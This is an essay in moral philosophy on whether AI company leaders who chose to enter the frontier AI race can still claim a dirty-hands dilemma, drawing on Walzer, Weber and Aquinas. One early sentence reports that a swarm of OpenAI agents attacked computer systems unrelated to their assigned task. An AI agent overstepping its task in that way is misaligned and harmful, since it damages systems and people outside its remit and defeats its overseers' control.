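# Whether AI leaders who chose to enter the race can still claim a dirty-hands dilemma

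## What a dirty-hands dilemma is and how AI leaders claim one

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Their founders and leaders have warned for years that the technology could do catastrophic harm, either because someone misuses it or because humans lose control of it. They build it anyway, and usually say that holding back would be worse. Critics answer that these people chose to enter the field and made the competition fiercer by entering, so they cannot now use the competition as an excuse. The dispute is a new case of an old problem in moral philosophy, known as dirty hands, about whether a person can be right to do something and still do wrong by doing it. Critics also question whether someone can claim such a dilemma after helping to create it.

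Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the leaders' side in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or simply hands the technology to authoritarian powers, while "building it too fast is reckless" (Amodei, 2026). He thinks the benefits could include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. Anthropic's answer was a "middle way" of building carefully and succeeding commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety. By September, Amodei thought the middle way also needed a slower pace, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their assigned task over the summer.

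The claim rests largely on fear of authoritarian governments. In an earlier essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) excerpted in January, Amodei named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." He named AI companies as the next tier of risk because they control the data centres and the expertise, and some reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day.

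Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He recalled the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all" and said that part of his answer was that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He also conceded a tension in Anthropic's strategy, which is that a company in the lead can pull its rivals toward safer practices more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes in handling this tension, but he thought its record validated the strategy overall. He called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable."

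Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also describes a path between two dangers, but his dangers are different. In posts from September 2026, which Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said that humanity could lose control of the future to AI, or that a single person or company could use an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. Avoiding both means "walking a narrow middle path." Both dangers come from building AI, so they give Altman no obvious reason to be in the race, except perhaps that one more strong laboratory makes it harder for any other to dominate. His reasons for building appear elsewhere. In October, he argued that the world should accept some risk of misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits far outweigh them, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026).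 On November 30, he asked for limits on how smart superintelligence may get relative to people while calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI," according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, gave a shorter response to Amodei's September essay, "Dario is right," which Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* along with Musk's long-standing view that artificial general intelligence is a greater risk to mankind than nuclear weapons. If Musk was endorsing the essay's argument, he was claiming Amodei's predicament too, but his view of the risk is by itself a reason not to build the technology.

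These leaders rarely use the words "dirty hands." The label is an interpretation, and journalists have supplied much of the tragic language. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described an "extraordinary dilemma" in which companies either slow down and risk falling behind or press ahead and risk losing control. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* described leaders who fear the race they are trying to win. Philosophers use "dilemma" more strictly, and their sense fits the leaders' statements less well than one might expect.

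### Dilemmas and hard choices

In a moral dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines it, an agent ought to do one thing, ought to do another, and can do either but not both. With $O$ for "ought" and $C$ for "can":

$$O(A), \qquad O(B), \qquad \neg C(A \wedge B)$$

A dilemma must also be a conflict in which neither requirement overrides the other, and most apparent dilemmas fail this condition. In Plato's example, a friend lends you a weapon, goes out of his mind and asks for it back. You owe him the weapon and you ought to protect people from harm. You cannot do both, but preventing harm plainly matters more, so the conflict has a right answer. The standard contrasting case is in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, where a guard in a Nazi camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live and says that both will die if she refuses.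 Neither requirement overrides the other here, because both come from the same duty and a duty cannot override itself.

Many philosophers deny that even Sophie faces a dilemma, partly on logical grounds. Suppose that "ought" implies "can," and that anyone who ought to do $A$ and ought to do $B$ ought to do both. Sophie ought to save each child. It follows that she ought to save both, and therefore that she can, which is false. Anyone who believes in dilemmas has to give up one of the two principles. Bernard Williams, for example, gave up the second. Opponents of dilemmas say that Sophie's duty is to save one child or the other, and that she fulfils it whichever she picks.

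In a genuine dilemma, neither of the two duties is stronger, and learning more facts would not help. This differs from uncertainty, since everyone agrees that people sometimes cannot tell which duty is stronger even though one of them is.

By this standard, the September passage from Amodei does not describe a dilemma, because it leaves a middle way. A company that builds carefully brings about the benefits, keeps autocrats from being the only ones with the technology, and avoids recklessness. The situation becomes a dilemma only if competition from rivals means that a company that slows down falls behind and can no longer do whatever good its position allowed. Axios described the situation this way, and the tension Amodei described in November comes close to it: Anthropic ought to lead because leading gives it influence over other companies, but leading also speeds up the field, which Anthropic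 ought not to do.

Even then, one requirement might override the other. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and says the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Axios quoted him alongside US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that if China pulled ahead in AI "then nothing else matters." A critic who starts from Hubinger's estimate will say that the duty not to build easily outweighs the duty to stay ahead, while Bessent thinks the reverse. On either view there is a right answer, and the disagreement is largely about facts: whether other builders would stop, how much a lead is worth, and whether a careful company in front lowers or raises the risk. This looks much more like a hard decision under uncertainty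 than like Sophie's choice.

### Walzer's guilty politician

A person has dirty hands when they do what is right or necessary, all things considered, and still commit a real wrong by doing it. Dirty hands therefore do not require a strict dilemma, because there can be a right choice that still leaves the person who makes it guilty.

The idea of a dirty-hands dilemma goes back to Machiavelli, but its current form and name come from the American political theorist Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*. His best-known case concerns a politician who wins office during a long colonial war by promising peace. He and his friends "have no responsibility for the war" and have steadfastly opposed it. He goes to the colonial capital to open negotiations with the rebels and finds the city under a terrorist campaign. The authorities hold a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where bombs are hidden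 in apartment buildings, set to go off within twenty-four hours. Someone asks the politician to authorize torture. He believes that torture is abominable, "not just sometimes, but always," and angrily said so during his campaign. He gives the order to save the people who might otherwise die.

Walzer thinks the politician did what he should have done and also "committed a moral crime," so sorrow is not enough. Augustine's melancholy soldier feels sad about killing in a just war but, in Augustine's view, has done nothing wrong. Walzer's politician is guilty, and his willingness to acknowledge his guilt, and perhaps to do penance, is the only evidence he can give us that he is good enough for politics.

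This sounds like a contradiction, and some philosophers say it is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* gives Kai Nielsen's version of the complaint. Nielsen argues that a politician facing two evils should choose the lesser, and that although he will feel guilty afterwards, this does not make him guilty. Walzer had already answered a similar view, that guilt is merely useful because it stops leaders from breaking good rules too readily. He pointed out that a leader who accepts this theory has no reason to believe he is guilty, so the useful feeling will tend to fade. This is a good reply to people who want leaders to feel guilty but deny that they did wrong. It is weaker against Nielsen, who can accept that the feeling fades. Still, Walzer observed that people who break a serious moral rule for good reasons defend themselves and are rarely proud, and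 do not talk as if the rule had lapsed.

A moral remainder is whatever someone still owes or rightly feels after making the best available choice. It can include guilt, an apology owed, or a duty to repair the damage. A remainder can exist even when no wrong took place. An army medic who saves a soldier's life by amputating a leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain but has done no wrong. W. D. Ross thought that a person who breaks a fairly trivial promise in order to help someone in need should still make it up to the promisee. An AI company could likewise owe a good deal to people it put at risk, even if its choice was entirely right.

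Walzer was writing about politicians, but he did not confine dirty hands to politics, so the problem could extend to company executives. He thought politics raises it most dramatically because politicians claim to act for others while also serving themselves, rule over others, and use violence against them. AI executives at least claim to act on everyone's behalf ("we are unapologetically on Team Humanity" is Altman's phrase), and they take chances with the safety of people who never elected them. Their account of competition also resembles Walzer's, in which the politician hustles because his rivals will, and "it is the others who set the terms of the competition."

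Whether someone faces a dirty-hands dilemma may depend more on the stakes than on their job. In 1973 Walzer counted an election deal over school construction contracts as a case of dirty hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that he later restricted such cases to something like a "supreme emergency," in which the survival of a whole community is in question. Amodei's aim of preventing a permanent AI-backed tyranny could meet this later test if the threat is real and his company's work reduces it. His aim of curing diseases sooner is good but would not meet it.

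Jennifer Rubenstein studied aid agencies in refugee camps where armed factions exploit the food and medicine they provide. The agencies do not intentionally harm anyone, so she proposed calling their hands "spattered" by others instead of dirty. Part of what AI leaders describe is similar, because when Anthropic releases a strong model and its rivals respond by hurrying, some of the danger comes from the rivals. But a company that trains a system it believes to be dangerous is taking that risk itself, so "spattered" does not describe that part of its conduct.

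### What the leaders might be claiming

An AI leader who says "we had no good option" could mean that every option open to the company is wrong, including not building. The leader could instead be offering a lesser-evil justification, which says that building such technology would ordinarily be wrong, but the company may do it because every available alternative is worse. Or the leader may be asking for sympathy instead of blame. People often conflate these three, though one can easily be justified without the others.

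Walzer's politician could make the first two claims at once. Refusing to torture would have failed the people in the apartment buildings, but torturing was a crime. He took the course that was better on the whole and remains guilty of it. Nielsen agrees that he should choose the lesser evil but denies that doing so makes him guilty. Neither gives an argument for sympathy instead of blame. Walzer says we would honor such a person for the good he did and punish him for the bad, if there were an authority able to do it. He borrows J. L. Austin's distinction between an excuse, which typically admits a fault, and a justification, which typically denies one. He finds both in Hamlet's line "I must be cruel only to be kind," which admits cruelty and then defends it. A plea of dirty hands must also include both an admission of wrongdoing and a defense of the act.

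The leaders admit little wrongdoing in their statements. Amodei admits mistakes in how Anthropic handled the tension between leading and accelerating, but defends the strategy itself. He also writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that "we will not put the world in harm's way" to reach AI's benefits, and in his September posts he wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. These are promises not to do wrong, and leaders who keep to them cannot plead that competition forced their company to do something reckless. Altman's October argument weighs benefits against scams and hacks, which is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning rather than a tragic choice. The dirty-hands reading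 is therefore generous in one way, because it credits the leaders with a moral seriousness about their own wrongdoing that their statements mostly lack. It fits best where Amodei concedes that his own strategy contributes to what he fears.

It is harder to show that any AI leader has appealed for sympathy. Fortune presented its interview with Altman as one about personal strain, and its headline quotes him saying "You get used to anything," but the framing was the magazine's. When the interviewer asked how he felt about the future of AI, Altman said he was mostly grateful that more people were grappling with the issues. Still, coverage of AI often portrays leaders as burdened, and Walzer warned about this kind of figure. He called him the suffering servant, a man who does terrible things with a heavy heart and tells everyone that they cannot know how much he suffers for it. Walzer agrees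 that they cannot know, because the man himself decides how much he must suffer. Walzer suspected such people of masochism or hypocrisy, and added that the suspicion is often wrong, though not always.

### The forfeiture argument

Critics reply that the leaders have lost the right to talk this way. Landymore jokes about Altman's worry that AI is moving too fast: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." Umoh is more careful, writing that the longer people take part in a system they later call dangerous, the harder it gets to tell principled dissent from "retrospective absolution."

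Other critics doubt the leaders' sincerity, which is a separate complaint. Vice President JD Vance, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026), said that AI companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse." Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. If they are right, there may be no anguish to discuss. The forfeiture argument is more interesting because it applies to a founder who means every word. It goes like this:

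1. A person may claim a dilemma only if the person's own wrongdoing did not produce it. (This is the origin condition.)
2. The founders of the AI companies helped to create the competitive pressure that now makes all their options bad.
3. They did wrong by entering the field, and that is how they helped to create the pressure.
4. So they cannot claim a dirty-hands dilemma.

Walzer's torture case shows why the origin condition is attractive. He specifies that the politician bore no responsibility for the war. If the politician had instead started the war for his own advancement and now faced the bombs, most readers would feel differently about him. It is less clear whether they would think he no longer faces a terrible choice, or that he still faces one but has no business asking for their sympathy. Philosophers call a dilemma self-imposed when it arises from the agent's own earlier wrongdoing.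 The usual example is someone who knowingly makes two promises that cannot both be kept. He is to blame for the conflict, but he still owes both people what he promised them.

The premise that entering was wrong is also ambiguous. If founding an AI company was itself a dirty-hands act, it was the right thing to do, all things considered, but still a wrong. If a wrong of that kind barred the founder from pleading dirty hands later, Walzer's politician would lose any later claim that grew out of his first justified order, and hardly anyone could dirty their hands twice in the same crisis. The argument is more plausible if "wrong" means wrong on balance, so that the founders should have stayed out. That accusation is stronger and harder to prove, since the founders' stated reason for entering was that less careful people would otherwise build the technology.

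The argument most weakens the request for sympathy instead of blame. Someone who wrongly helped create a bad situation has a weak claim to be excused because of it, however painful it has become. The argument also threatens the claim that every option is wrong, but only if the origin condition limits which dilemmas can exist. If the condition limits only who is entitled to plead one, the founders may be in exactly the position they describe without being entitled to plead it.

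The forfeiture argument's effect on the lesser-evil justification depends on whether a founder is defending the decision to enter the race or the decision to continue. A founder can say that entering was the lesser evil when the company began, but this contradicts the argument's premise that entering was wrong. A founder can also say that continuing is the lesser evil in late 2026, given the rivals and governments that now exist. The forfeiture argument doesn't affect this second claim, because whether Anthropic or OpenAI would make things better or worse by stopping tomorrow depends on what would happen next, not on whether their founders did anything wrong.

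## Choosing a role, causing a danger and doing wrong

Critics of the AI companies often put their complaint as a question. When Kampmark (2026), in *Counterfeit righteousness*, attacked Anthropic's call for a slower pace, the summary printed with the column listed the disasters that the builders of superintelligence now warn about and ended, "So why did they develop it?" The question implies that they chose this, which could mean that a founder entered the field voluntarily, foresaw the conflict, helped to cause the danger, or did wrong by entering. These claims are easy to confuse because all four describe ways of bringing something on oneself.

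In the philosophers' sense, a dilemma is self-imposed only if it results from the person's own wrongdoing. A founder's dilemma would not count as self-imposed unless entering the race was wrong, even if the founder entered freely, knew what was coming and added to the danger.

### Testing the conditions one at a time

Suppose an earthquake fills a hospital, and a doctor from another city volunteers to help. She has one operating table and two patients who will die without surgery. She chose to come, knowing that triage would mean picking between patients. The doctor in the next ward faces the same choice, but the army ordered him to come. Philosophers may disagree about whether this is a strict dilemma, but the answer is the same for both doctors. If volunteering makes any difference, it makes people think better of her.

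Foresight makes a little more difference. A third doctor who expected a quiet ward can say that she never imagined having to do this, and the volunteer can't. But that is the only difference, and expecting the choice doesn't make it any easier for the volunteer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia uses lifeguards to illustrate role-related obligations, which people have because of their job or position. A lifeguard's abilities and contract oblige her to help swimmers when most other people on the beach have no such duty. If two swimmers are drowning too far apart for her to reach both, she probably doesn't face a strict dilemma, because few people would say that she does wrong whichever one she saves. A defence lawyer may have a harder conflict. If her client tells her where a body is, she may owe it to the dead person's family to tell them, but her role forbids it. She has the duty of confidentiality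 only because she chose to be a lawyer. If choosing a role cancelled every conflict it led to, no professional could ever face a conflict between job and conscience.

AI executives have duties to investors, staff and customers that can conflict with what they owe everyone else. But a role can give someone weighty duties only if it is a decent role to take on. A getaway driver who loses his nerve and drives off has let his accomplices down, but nobody thinks he was torn between two real obligations. So founders can't create a serious duty to stay in the race just by taking investors' money. They need an independent reason to think the company should exist.

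People can also cause harm without doing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Bill, who is driving at a legal speed and has the right of way when a seven-year-old boy on a sled skids under his car and dies. Bill could not have seen the boy coming. He caused the death and will probably feel something like guilt, but he is not at fault.

A firefighter who started the fire is a better test, because whether his predicament is self-imposed depends on how he started it. Fire crews sometimes burn a strip of brush to deprive an approaching wildfire of fuel. Suppose a firefighter does this carefully and for good reason, but the wind turns and carries his fire toward two farmhouses, and he can reach only one in time. He volunteered for the work, knew that such burns can escape, and lit the fire, but his predicament is still not self-imposed, because he did nothing wrong. Now suppose he lit the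 same fire because he was bored. He must still try to save one of the farmhouses, but this time his own wrongdoing put him in that position, and the families would be much less sympathetic if he told them how agonizing the choice had been.

Someone who knowingly makes two incompatible promises is like the arsonist, because making the second promise is itself wrong. In both cases the wrong also creates the conflict, but not every wrong committed in taking on a role does so. If the volunteer doctor had forged her references, she would have done wrong by entering the ward, but the forgery would not have caused the shortage of operating tables. Similarly, a founder who broke a promise to a former employer would not thereby have a self-imposed dilemma about racing. The dilemma is self-imposed only if the wrong consists in, or leads to, the pressure that the founder now complains about.

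| Case | Entered voluntarily | Foresaw the conflict | Helped cause it | Caused it by doing wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who volunteers for a disaster ward | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lifeguard with two drowning swimmers | Yes | As a possibility | No | No |
| Firefighter whose careful burn escapes | Yes | As a risk | Yes | No |
| Firefighter who commits arson | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Person who knowingly makes two incompatible promises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

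### Where the founders fit

Amodei's own account makes him comparable to one of the two firefighters, and the dispute is about which one. He writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would speed up medical research. By 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic, he was working on the technology's risks and asking himself whether to be in the field at all. So he entered voluntarily and with foresight. He concedes that a leading company accelerates the field, which is a form of contribution, but not that entering was wrong. His defence is roughly that of the firefighter who burns the strip of brush, since the theory behind Anthropic was that a company that built carefully would leave the world facing less danger from AI than if nobody had founded it.

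Other leaders had foresight too. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers people who think the companies' warnings are a scheme to raise their share prices. He points out that the leaders gave these warnings before they had AI companies to promote, and that many of them started before they had jobs in the field. This is good evidence that they are sincere, but it also weakens any founder's claim to have entered the race without knowing the danger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic after more than three years of training models there and at OpenAI, says that executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press. Kampmark quotes him and remarks that Coxon's own hands are somewhat dirty.

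Someone who knowingly adds to a grave danger does wrong unless they have a good reason. What the founders knew and what they caused are therefore evidence that they should have stayed out of the race. But a critic must also show that their reason for entering was not good enough, and the fact that they chose to enter does not show this.

### Politicians choose too

The best reply to the simple version of the forfeiture argument is that it would also rule out Walzer's own main cases of dirty hands. Walzer says that the men in those two cases, the candidate offered a corrupt deal and the politician asked to authorize torture, "have in an important sense chosen" to face the dilemma. He adds that his cases don't show what it would be like to fall into one. He also thinks people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things, and that good people who go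 into politics may have reasons to give up that right. Mixed motives don't rule out a dirty-hands dilemma either. The politician who orders torture had used a national crisis to seek power, and his promise of peace was honest, though he had some sense of its advantages.

Walzer allows some mockery of people who walk into such situations. When the local party boss offers the candidate his deal, most of us would say that the candidate shouldn't be surprised, and that if he didn't want to get his hands dirty, "he should have stayed at home." But this criticism is aimed at a candidate who enters and then refuses to do what winning requires. Walzer regards the decision to run as a commitment, to everyone who thinks the election is important, to do whatever is necessary within rational limits to win. That decision is therefore part of the reason the candidate ought to make the deal, even though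 the deal is still wrong. This argument applies only partly to founders of AI companies. Anthropic's early supporters may have wanted a careful company to succeed, but most of the people who bear the risk were never asked for their support.

In *Politics as a Vocation*, a speech given at Munich University and published in 1919, Weber was harsher about what people accept when they enter. He said that anyone who takes up politics "lets himself in for the diabolic forces lurking in all violence," must know this beforehand, and is responsible for what may become of him. He thought people who want to save their souls should look elsewhere. AI companies do not use violence to get their way, but Weber also made the broader point that good ends often require "morally dubious means or at least dangerous ones," which is close to how the companies describe their own work. He did not conclude that people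 who accept these terms lose any claim to a tragic choice. He found it immensely moving when a mature person feels responsible for the consequences of what he does and reaches a point where he says, "Here I stand; I can do no other."

If choosing to enter a role barred a person from claiming a dirty-hands dilemma, Walzer's and Weber's politicians would all lose the claim, as would nearly everyone else for whom philosophers devised the idea. Barring only those who foresaw what the role would involve would still exclude Weber's politician, who is supposed to know exactly what he is doing.

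An AI company faces its conflict again with every new model. A critic might say that this sets it apart from politicians, who face such choices rarely, but politicians probably face them more often than that. *‘Learning how not to be good’*, a paper on Machiavelli, argues that the standard view of dirty hands is too static because it treats the clash between ordinary and political morality as rare and momentary. If the clash is a regular part of political life, politicians also choose a role that brings recurring conflict.

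But Weber's "ethic of responsibility" also counts against the founders. It requires people to answer for the foreseeable results of their actions, including those that come about through the ordinary failings of others. Some politicians said that responsibility fell on other people, whose stupidity or baseness they were going to eradicate, and Weber thought nine out of ten of them were windbags. A founder who could foresee that rivals would respond to a strong model by hurrying has to count their hurry among the results of releasing it, even though the rivals are also responsible. On Weber's view, then, a founder may face a tragic choice and still be unable to blame the competition for it.

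### Adding a competitor

Standing for office differs from founding an AI company because Walzer's politician fills an office that exists whether or not he runs. If he stays at home, someone else wins the election, goes to the colonial capital and hears about the bombs. If the founders of an AI company stay out of the race, nobody has to take their place, and there may be one fewer competitor. A country also needs a government at all times, but nobody needs another company at the frontier. Founders argue that someone will build the technology whatever they do. That is a prediction, though, rather than a need like the need for a government, and each founder who acts on it makes it a little more likely to come true.

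Defenders of the founders can answer that politicians intensify contests too. Walzer excused the politician's hustling partly because others set the terms of the competition, but every candidate is one of those "others" to his rivals. If a reformer accepts the party boss's deal, an opponent who had hoped to win honestly may now feel that he needs a deal too. The reformer has added to the pressure that led him to accept the deal, yet Walzer still treats him as a good man with dirty hands.

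I think this answer works for the election deal, but not for the torture case. A dirtier campaign leads to more lies and more bad building contracts, but it does not put bombs in apartment buildings. In AI, the contest produces some of the danger. Amodei accepts that the pursuit of profit can push companies into a "race to the bottom" that increases the danger. A closer political comparison would be a candidate who promises to get tough with a nuclear-armed neighbour, pushes his rivals into matching him, and then as president faces a crisis that all those promises helped to bring on. He helped cause the crisis, even though the presidency would have existed without him.

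The comparison also shows the limits of the objection. If the neighbour needed deterring, the candidate may have been right to make his promise, even though it contributed to the crisis. Similarly, the fact that a new company adds a competitor bears on whether it contributed to the danger, but we need a further argument to show that it did wrong.

Founders can also question how much they added to the race. Amodei had worked in AI for years before Anthropic existed and would presumably have continued elsewhere, so the company partly replaced work that would have happened anyway. A new competitor can change what companies compete on, too. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices made them choose it. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right,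 Anthropic has made the race both faster and somewhat more careful, and the net effect is an empirical question.

### Founders and their successors

The objection that a leader adds a competitor to the race mostly doesn't apply when an existing company appoints a new leader. In August 2026, DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in a restructuring that followed model delays and several prominent departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory, and Hassabis became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*). If Kavukcuoglu had refused, Alphabet would presumably have picked someone else, and the number of competitors would have been the same.

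This makes an appointed leader more like Walzer's politician than a founder is. The politician isn't responsible for the colonial war, but he too took over an organization that had helped create his problem, since the government he now leads has been fighting that war. The Stanford Encyclopedia allows that businesses and nations can have obligations of their own, as long as they have, or should have, a central point of view from which they make decisions. A company could therefore face a self-imposed dilemma while its new chief executive does not. When he says "we had no good option" on the company's behalf, critics can fairly bring up the company's history, but they can't hold it against him personally if he had no part in it.

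Suppose that founding DeepMind was wrong, and that Hassabis in July and Kavukcuoglu in August each had to decide whether to delay a model for more safety tests while rivals released theirs. The model, the rivals and the risks were the same, so it would be odd if only one of them faced a dilemma. It is easier to believe that both faced the same conflict and that Hassabis had less right to complain about it. This suggests that the origin condition is more plausible as a rule about who may plead a dilemma than about which dilemmas exist.

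Appointed leaders can't excuse themselves for long by saying they inherited the race, because their own decisions intensify it. Sundar Pichai did not found Google, but he took it over in 2015, a few months before OpenAI existed, so he inherited less of the race than his job title suggests. *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he conceded that Google needed to improve at coding but rejected claims that it was losing. *谷歌CEO：公司正牺牲云业务短期收入支持前沿AI研发* (每经网, 2026), a Chinese business-news report, says that in October he called frontier models a non-negotiable priority and said Google was moving some computing power from its cloud business to frontier AI research. The headline describes this as sacrificing short-term cloud revenue. Competition helps explain the decision, which also puts more pressure on Google's competitors. If that decision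 was wrong, any dilemma it leads to will be of Pichai's own making, even though he was appointed to his role.

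## Aquinas on people trapped by their own earlier fault

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, argued that people whose own wrongdoing seems to leave them only wrong options can sometimes escape by giving up the wrongdoing. His examples include a vain man and a sinful priest. The argument bears on AI founders because critics often accuse them of something they are still doing. If racing is wrong, a founder can stop, and it is not obvious what would then remain of the dilemma.

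### The medieval dispute

Medieval writers called a person in a dilemma *perplexus*. As Boulter explains in *Moral Dilemmas in Medieval Thought* (2012), a review of M. V. Dougherty's book of that name, the word could describe someone who was merely confused about what to do, or someone who was ensnared, with no innocent option left. Everyone agreed that confusion was common, but they disagreed about whether anyone is ever ensnared.

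Gratian, who compiled an influential collection of church law in the twelfth century, thought that people are sometimes trapped between two evils. A heading in his *The Treatise on Laws* advises "That the lesser of two evils should be chosen," and founders who defend racing as the lesser evil are following that advice. But the scholars who wrote notes on his text thought an innocent option always exists, according to Mann's review of Dougherty's *Moral Dilemmas in Medieval Thought*. In one of their cases, a man is hiding a fugitive, and the fugitive's enemy asks where he is. In their view, betraying the fugitive and lying would both be sins, but the man can refuse to answer, and the enemy is then responsible for any evil that follows. By the same reasoning, a founder could decline to build dangerous AI, and if a worse company built it, that company would be to blame.

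On the standard reading, Aquinas thought that people can be caught between wrongs only through their own prior fault. Such a person is perplexed *secundum quid* ("in a certain respect"). Someone caught through no prior fault would be perplexed *simpliciter* ("simply"), which Aquinas thought impossible. Mann compares the first category to criminal mammals, which exist, and the second to reptilian mammals, which do not.

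On this reading of Aquinas, people face a dilemma only if their own earlier wrongdoing produced it. This is almost the reverse of the origin condition in the forfeiture argument, which lets people claim a dilemma only if their own wrongdoing did not produce it. A founder who told Aquinas that every option was wrong would be admitting to an earlier fault. So critics can't cite him for the view that wrongdoers have no dilemmas, though the philosopher Alan Donagan and others have made modern use of his distinction. They can still use his account of how a wrongdoer gets out of a dilemma.

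### The vain man and the sinful priest

In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas asks whether people do wrong when they follow a mistaken conscience. He has already argued that going against one's conscience is always wrong, even when it is mistaken, because the person is choosing what he believes to be evil. But following a mistaken conscience can also be wrong, since the people who killed the apostles thought they were serving God. An objector points out that a man with a mistaken conscience will then sin whatever he does, which seems unfair.

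Aquinas replies that granting one absurdity in a logical argument leads to others, and that morality works the same way. Suppose a man seeking "empty glory" ought to give to the poor. If he gives in order to be admired, he sins, and if he doesn't give, he neglects his duty. Yet he is "not in a dilemma, since he can abandon his bad intention" and give for a better reason.

The man's reasoning goes wrong because it treats his vanity as fixed. With $F$ for "the fault continues," $D$ for doing the duty and $W$ for "wrong," what he knows is

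$$F \rightarrow \big(W(D) \wedge W(\neg D)\big)$$

He is trapped only if $F$ is true, and he can make $F$ false. Aquinas had already set out this structure in his earlier *De Veritate*. In Question 17, on conscience, he says that a correct conscience binds in all circumstances, but a false one binds only on condition that it lasts, and the person can lay it aside without sin. Here he calls this binding *secundum quid*, meaning that the obligation is real while the error remains.

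In the *Summa*, Aquinas gives the same answer for people whose moral beliefs are mistaken through their own negligence. If a man thinks he is obliged to sleep with another man's wife, his sincerity does not excuse him, because he has failed to learn something he ought to know. He can still avoid doing wrong by correcting the mistake. Aquinas does excuse a man who honestly mistakes the woman for his own wife, because that error concerns a circumstance and involves no negligence.

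A priest's office requires him to administer the sacraments, but if he is in mortal sin, he sins by doing so. In *Whether wicked men sin in administering the sacraments*, another article of the *Summa*, Aquinas says that such a priest is not unconditionally perplexed, because he can repent and then do his job lawfully. He is perplexed only if he wants to stay in sin, and Aquinas finds nothing unreasonable in his being perplexed in that case. Aquinas makes an exception for emergencies, such as when someone brings the priest a dying child. The priest may then baptize the child without sin, since even a layperson could do so and he is just helping someone in need.

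In these cases, nobody else loses anything when the person gives up the fault. The poor still get the money and the parish still gets its sacraments. A founder who gives up an AI company may also give up whatever good the company does, which is the main reason the comparison needs care.

### Jephthah's vow

In the Book of Judges, Jephthah vows that if God gives him victory, he will sacrifice whoever first comes out of his house to meet him. He wins, and his daughter comes out. He has already made the vow, so he cannot escape his dilemma by giving up a bad intention.

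In *Whether a vow should always be about a better good*, Aquinas says that some things good in themselves may turn out badly, and that when they do, a vow to do them "must not be kept." He repeats a saying he attributes to Jerome, that Jephthah was foolish to make his vow and wicked to keep it. On the most natural reading, Jephthah could have broken his word without doing wrong.

In *Jefte w tarapatach*, the Polish translation of a 1991 paper, Mann (2017) argued that modern philosophers had misread Aquinas and that Aquinas did not trace every dilemma to an earlier fault. In the next article, Aquinas says that every vow to God must be kept. He also notes that the spirit of the Lord had come upon Jephthah before he made the vow, which makes it hard to treat the vow as a sin. Mann concluded that Aquinas had described a man who would do wrong whether he kept his vow or broke it, and who had done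 nothing wrong to end up in that position.

Aquinas's discussion of accidents at Mass includes other possible dilemmas. In one, a priest has consecrated the wine when he discovers that someone has poisoned it. The rules require him to drink it, but doing so would be suicide or testing God. Aquinas tells him to pour it into a vessel and keep it with the relics. Mann thought in 1991 that this might be advice on limiting the damage in a genuine dilemma. Dougherty argued in a 2011 book that there was no dilemma, because a priest who leaves poisoned wine undrunk does not sin. Dougherty's explanation seems better because it doesn't imply that Aquinas recommended a sin.

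In his review of the book, Mann conceded that Dougherty had "powerful evidence" for the standard reading. He still thought that neither Dougherty nor Aquinas had fully dealt with Jephthah, since one can interpret the two articles as fitting the standard reading or not. This leaves some doubt about whether Aquinas thought innocent people could be trapped. That doubt matters less for the forfeiture argument, which concerns people at fault.

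### Faults that can't be taken back

For people at fault, it matters more whether an innocent way out always exists. Dougherty finds no answer in Aquinas and turns to the commentator Johannes Capreolus (1380–1444). By Capreolus's time, a tradition had developed of arguing on Aquinas's behalf that people can resolve even dilemmas caused by their own past faults without choosing a lesser evil. Schenk (1990), in *Perplexus supposito quodam*, reads Aquinas less optimistically, as holding that sin can be unavoidable for someone who still has an evil intention, and often also for someone who regrets an old fault but lives with its lasting effects.

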